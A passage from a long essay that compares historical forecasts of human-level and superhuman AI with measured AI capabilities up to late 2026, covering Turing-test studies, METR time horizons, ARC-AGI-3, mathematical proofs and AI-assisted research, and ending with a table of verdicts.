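| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
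| Beat the best at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The two mathematical results came after Alexander's count. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. In October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. If even a few of these solutions are correct, the 2016 median for publishable theorems was forty years too late and the 2022 median eleven years too late.

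Respondents were usually too pessimistic about language, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about physical tasks and some games. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between how soon they expected AI to master a task and whether it had done so was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander attributes the difference between the two surveys to a habit much like the one Platt described. Suppose people say "six years" whenever a problem sounds hard but not impossible. In 2016 they name 2022, and in 2022 they name 2028. If the event happens in 2023, the first group is off by one year and the second by five, though both gave the same answer. Between the surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, half the six-year shift that would have occurred if everyone had kept the distance fixed. The dates for the two mathematical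 milestones moved 24 and 29 years earlier, so respondents were taking at least some account of the news.

The institute's panel may have been too cautious about mathematics as well. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, the 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the problem was solved fourteen years before the deadline.

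The next forecasts to check are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would, among other things, build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's.

Accurate short-term forecasts do not show whose long-range date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage of those who expected HLMI later could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether higher scores will lead to machines that can do everything.

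### Forecasts outside AI

If long-range forecasts in other fields are usually poor, AI forecasters may be no worse than anyone else. Metaculus allows a comparison between AI and other subjects, though mostly over months rather than decades. The forecaster Vasco Grilo examined 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, and compared the site's score with that of Laplace's rule, the formula that Davidson took as his starting point. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to predict, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

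The most encouraging evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from military technology. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army researchers, assessed forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rated how far each had come true and judged the overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information did better than those about physical effects. But armies take decades to develop and buy equipment, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could describe projects that had already begun. The army could also help make a forecast come true by paying for the technology.

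Carie Mullins's retrospective study covered a wider range of technologies. She took forecasts from published documents and compared the predicted dates with the actual ones. This makes her study more relevant to human-level AI, where the dispute is mostly about timing. A study like this can include only forecasts precise enough to check. Those forecasts may be more accurate than the rest, because people who name a specific product and a level of performance probably know their subject better than people who make vague claims.

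The consultancy Arb Research marked the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, much as Armstrong's volunteers had marked Kurzweil's. Asimov came out best and Heinlein worst. The exercise has the same difficulties as the marking of Kurzweil, and the choice of writers adds some selection bias. Clarke is famous as a forecaster partly because he described communications satellites before they existed, and nobody collects the predictions of his forgotten contemporaries.

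Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019 and concluded that it was hard to learn much from. Besides the vague wording and the missing probabilities and baselines, he pointed out that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, and that past forecasts might not resemble the ones people now want to make. That last doubt is especially serious for human-level AI. In 1995, someone predicting the night-vision equipment of 2020 could examine existing equipment, measure how fast it was improving and ask the army what it planned to buy, but someone predicting human-level AI could do this only for the computers, as Moravec did.

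## 2023 to 2026: what AI could do when the dates came due

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before the thirty-year period in Vinge's essay ended. It was the most capable language model on the market, so its abilities give a fair idea of how close AI had come to what he had forecast.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

GPT-4's results were very uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest for American school students, it scored 30 out of 150, the expected score from guessing. Its rating in programming contests was in the bottom 5%. The standard version could process only about 6,000 words at a time, so it could not read a long report in one go or spend a week writing one.

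METR later measured how long a task GPT-4 could complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as four minutes.

GPT-4 could state more facts than any person, but it failed half of all four-minute programming tasks, so it did not surpass people at every kind of thinking. AI was therefore still well short of superhuman intelligence when Vinge's thirty years ended.

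### The Turing-test experiments

GPT-4 came much closer to meeting Turing's forecast. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested it and later models in five-minute text conversations. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), visitors to a website talked to either a person or a program and decided which it was. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used the same format with 500 paid participants. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) switched to the format Turing described, in which each judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and decides which is the person. Nearly 300 people took part, some of them students and the rest paid participants recruited online.

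| Year | Program | Judges took the program for a person | Judges took the person for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (best version) | 41% | 63% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| 2025 | ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% |

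(The 2023 figures are the ones Jones and Bergen first published. In 2025 the two percentages in each row add up to 100 because the judge had to choose.)

In the 2025 format, a program meets Turing's limit of 70% correct if judges pick it as the human at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 did so whether or not it was told to play a character. When it played one, judges picked it more often than they picked the real people.

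Language models had probably reached the 70% limit in 2023. Jones and Bergen describe a large public experiment from that year by Jannai and colleagues, in which people were right 68% of the time overall, though the conversations lasted only two minutes. In Jones and Bergen's own five-minute experiment, judges were right about 59% of the time with the best version of GPT-4 and 63% of the time with people, both below 70%.

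The experimenters told the models to act like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, which doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. A character written by people still counts toward Turing's forecast, because the forecast was about what people could program a computer to do.

ELIZA's score is a better reason for caution. The program, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly rearranges the user's own words into questions. If it can fool almost a quarter of the judges, many of them did not know what to ask. Judges with more practice or more time would probably do better. In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, each judge gets 24 times as long with each contestant.

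### Longer tasks

METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few tasks hard enough to measure its limits. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly sixteen hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR again warned that measurements at this length are noisy. The increase from four minutes to sixteen hours is 240-fold, or about eight doublings in three years.

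A sixteen-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. Naam puts the same model's horizon at four hours for 80% success. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks involves working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes.

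Data from inside the AI companies suggest that these objections matter a great deal. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from whose time is measured. METR's tasks take a generally skilled programmer several times as long as they would take a specialist in that exact area, perhaps up to ten times. A tenfold correction would reduce four hours to 24 minutes, which is still longer than either company's figure but could account for most of the gap. Even so, METR's tests may not be accurate for ordinary work. METR's *Notes* describe a study from March 2026 in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that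 passed automatic tests.

### Unfamiliar games

Critics have often argued that language models only repeat patterns from their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to check for this. The test puts an AI in a simple game it has never seen, with no instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

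The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, square the result, and cap the score at 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore gets 1% for the level. An AI that solved every level with about 26% more actions than the person would score 63%, since (1 ÷ 1.26)² ≈ 0.63, so a score of 63% doesn't necessarily mean that the AI failed 37% of the levels.

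When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores using different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it retain its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and that it used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

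The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which took the test under the same conditions. The higher score seems fairer for comparing it with people, because human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

Neither score shows how well Astra would handle a completely new kind of problem, because developers had known the test's format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives some evidence that this happened with Opus 5. On a private collection of puzzle games, the model improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Still, the rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months makes it very hard to argue that these systems can't learn anything new.

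### Research mathematics

Successors to the model that guessed answers in a school contest in 2023 were doing research mathematics in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. Two months later, Claude and Alpöge reportedly proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

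Other mathematicians need time to check such results. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, so neither proof could win one before late 2028. If either proof is correct, AI has helped solve a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof can be checked step by step and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

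### AI's share of AI research

Good and Vinge both expected machines to design better machines, so AI's role in AI research is especially relevant to their forecasts. METR studied this role at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. It found, based largely on test scores, that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's estimate that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

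METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers using AI as an assistant, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think more spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can spend more on experiments and staff without using more computing power to train its models.

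Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

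Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

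OpenAI has published more detail about its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents complete without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is roughly two hours, far below the sixteen hours METR, using its own tasks, measured for Mythos. Some of the improvement may also come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. The type of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

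People still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages still credited people with all the ideas they named.

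AI's share of AI research depends on what one counts. Anthropic says Claude wrote about 80% of the company's new code in May 2026. OpenAI's agents finish a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and people came up with almost all the central ideas that OpenAI's researchers could name.

In a July experiment, METR tested how well AI agents could find improvements themselves, using a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on one of the later records. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. People need about $2,500 of work for each 1%. METR estimated that the most cost-effective agent was better value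 than people up to a budget of about $3,300, and that people were better value above it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### What still goes wrong

In 2023, GPT-4 often could not do a task at all. The systems of 2026 can do parts of almost any office job, but people can't rely on them to do the whole job. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) mentions the agents' weak research judgement, poor experiment planning and work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

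Results on tests of office work were similar. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a multi-step process. On a test with real spreadsheets and reports, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

AI is further behind in physical work. A language model can explain how to repair a boiler, but no robot on sale can go into an unfamiliar house and repair one. This gap matters for judging Simon's forecast, which covered any work a man can do, but not if human-level AI is defined as intellectual work.

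### Whether human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), defines general intelligence as more than superficial competence in many fields. A system does not have to be perfect, have every human ability, work the way a person does or surpass people. The four point out that no individual person is good at everything, yet everyone accepts that people have general intelligence.

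They sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson of their university summarises. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think language models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any people reach it. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

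The argument is persuasive for the definition it uses. But the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and the two terms can mean very different things. A seven-year-old has general intelligence, but nobody would say she can do most jobs. People who ask when AGI will arrive usually want to know when AI will be able to do those jobs.

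In its Charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that created AGI. "I think it might be about this model", he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not make the claim formally, and the claim would be wrong by the Charter's definition. A month later, OpenAI's own agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, even though OpenAI has strong reasons to automate research.

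Marcus disagrees with both claims because he includes reliability in the definition. In 2022 he described AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. In May 2026, before Astra came out, he wrote that METR's graph covers only software tasks and does not show that a model can do *most* things a person can do in sixteen hours. One of his counterexamples is watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. Models may soon be able to do that, but his point about reliability still fits the evidence from OpenAI.

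ARC Prize uses another definition, in which AGI is a system that can learn new skills efficiently outside its training data. It does not call Astra AGI, despite Astra's score of 99.9%. The test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, so even a perfect score shows efficient learning only in worlds of that kind. ARC Prize had presented the test this way from the start, so it did not change its criteria after Astra's success.

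So most of this dispute is about what "human-level AI" means. Chen and colleagues could accept that agents fail at half of OpenAI's longer tasks, and Marcus could accept that models win olympiad medals, without changing sides. If the term means roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can do, the systems of late 2026 fall short, because a person still has to choose their tasks, check the results and finish much of the work. But they are close enough that a reasonable person with a looser definition can say human-level AI has arrived.

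### The verdicts

The forecasts in the table are graded against two definitions, one narrow and one demanding. For human-level AI, the narrow definition is the one Chen and colleagues use. A fair date for meeting it is July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The demanding definition requires a system to do the whole range of a person's work reliably and without supervision.

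Superhuman intelligence, narrowly defined, means surpassing the best people in one major field. AI may have done this in mathematics in 2026, if the proofs stand. This definition is generous, since Good and Vinge both meant the demanding one, which covers every intellectual activity. For the Turing test, the narrow definition is Turing's own five-minute limit. The demanding definition for Turing's prediction is the 2025 format with a success rate of at least 50%. For Kurzweil's prediction, it is the rules of his bet with Kapor.

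| Forecast | Deadline | Narrow definition | Demanding definition | Years late by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer can meet his five-minute limit | About 2000 | Late (2023) | Late (2025) | 23 to 25 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Late (1997) | Late (1997) | Nearly 30 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Late (2025) | Not met | 45, or 46 so far |
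| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | End of 2000 | Late (2026, if the proofs stand) | Not met | About 26 so far |
| Minsky, 1967: few parts of intellect remain beyond machines | 1987 or 1997 | Late (2025) | Not met | 28 to 39 |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | Late (2026, if the proofs stand) | Not met | About 22 so far |
| Moravec, about 1980: humanlike performance on a supercomputer | About 2000 | Late (2025) | Not met | 25, or 26 so far |
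| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Late (2026, if the proofs stand) | Not met | Nearly 4 so far |
| Vinge, 1993: the same, between 2005 and 2030 | End of 2030 | Right, if the proofs stand | Open | None |
| Moravec, 1998: humanlike performance on a $1,000 computer | About 2038 | Open | Open | None |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Right (2023) | Open | None |
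| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity | 2045 | Open | Open | None |

Three forecasts are missing from the table because they can't be marked fairly. Moravec's date of 1988 depended on someone spending billions of dollars on a machine that nobody built. Minsky probably never made the prediction that *Life* attributed to him. Turing's radio forecast about the unrestricted test does not come due until 2052, though a machine that won Kurzweil's bet would come close to refuting it.

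Good's miss of 1965 also counts for less than Simon's, because he gave only a better-than-even chance.

How human-level AI is defined can determine whether Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts were right, but it hardly matters for the oldest forecasts. Simon was 45 years too early if human-level AI arrived in 2025, and at least 46 years too early if it has yet to arrive.

Kurzweil's date comes first, at the end of 2029. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations makes a pass by then quite plausible, but the bet's two-hour conversations will be much harder, and the judges will know what is at stake. Someone also has to build a program to take the test, because AI companies sell assistants that readily admit to being AI. GPT-4.5 did well only when the experimenters told it to pretend to be human.

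Vinge's outer date, the end of 2030, is a year later, but his prediction requires much more. He expected creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough. AI still fails at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, and to meet his standard it would have to outdo the best researchers within four years.
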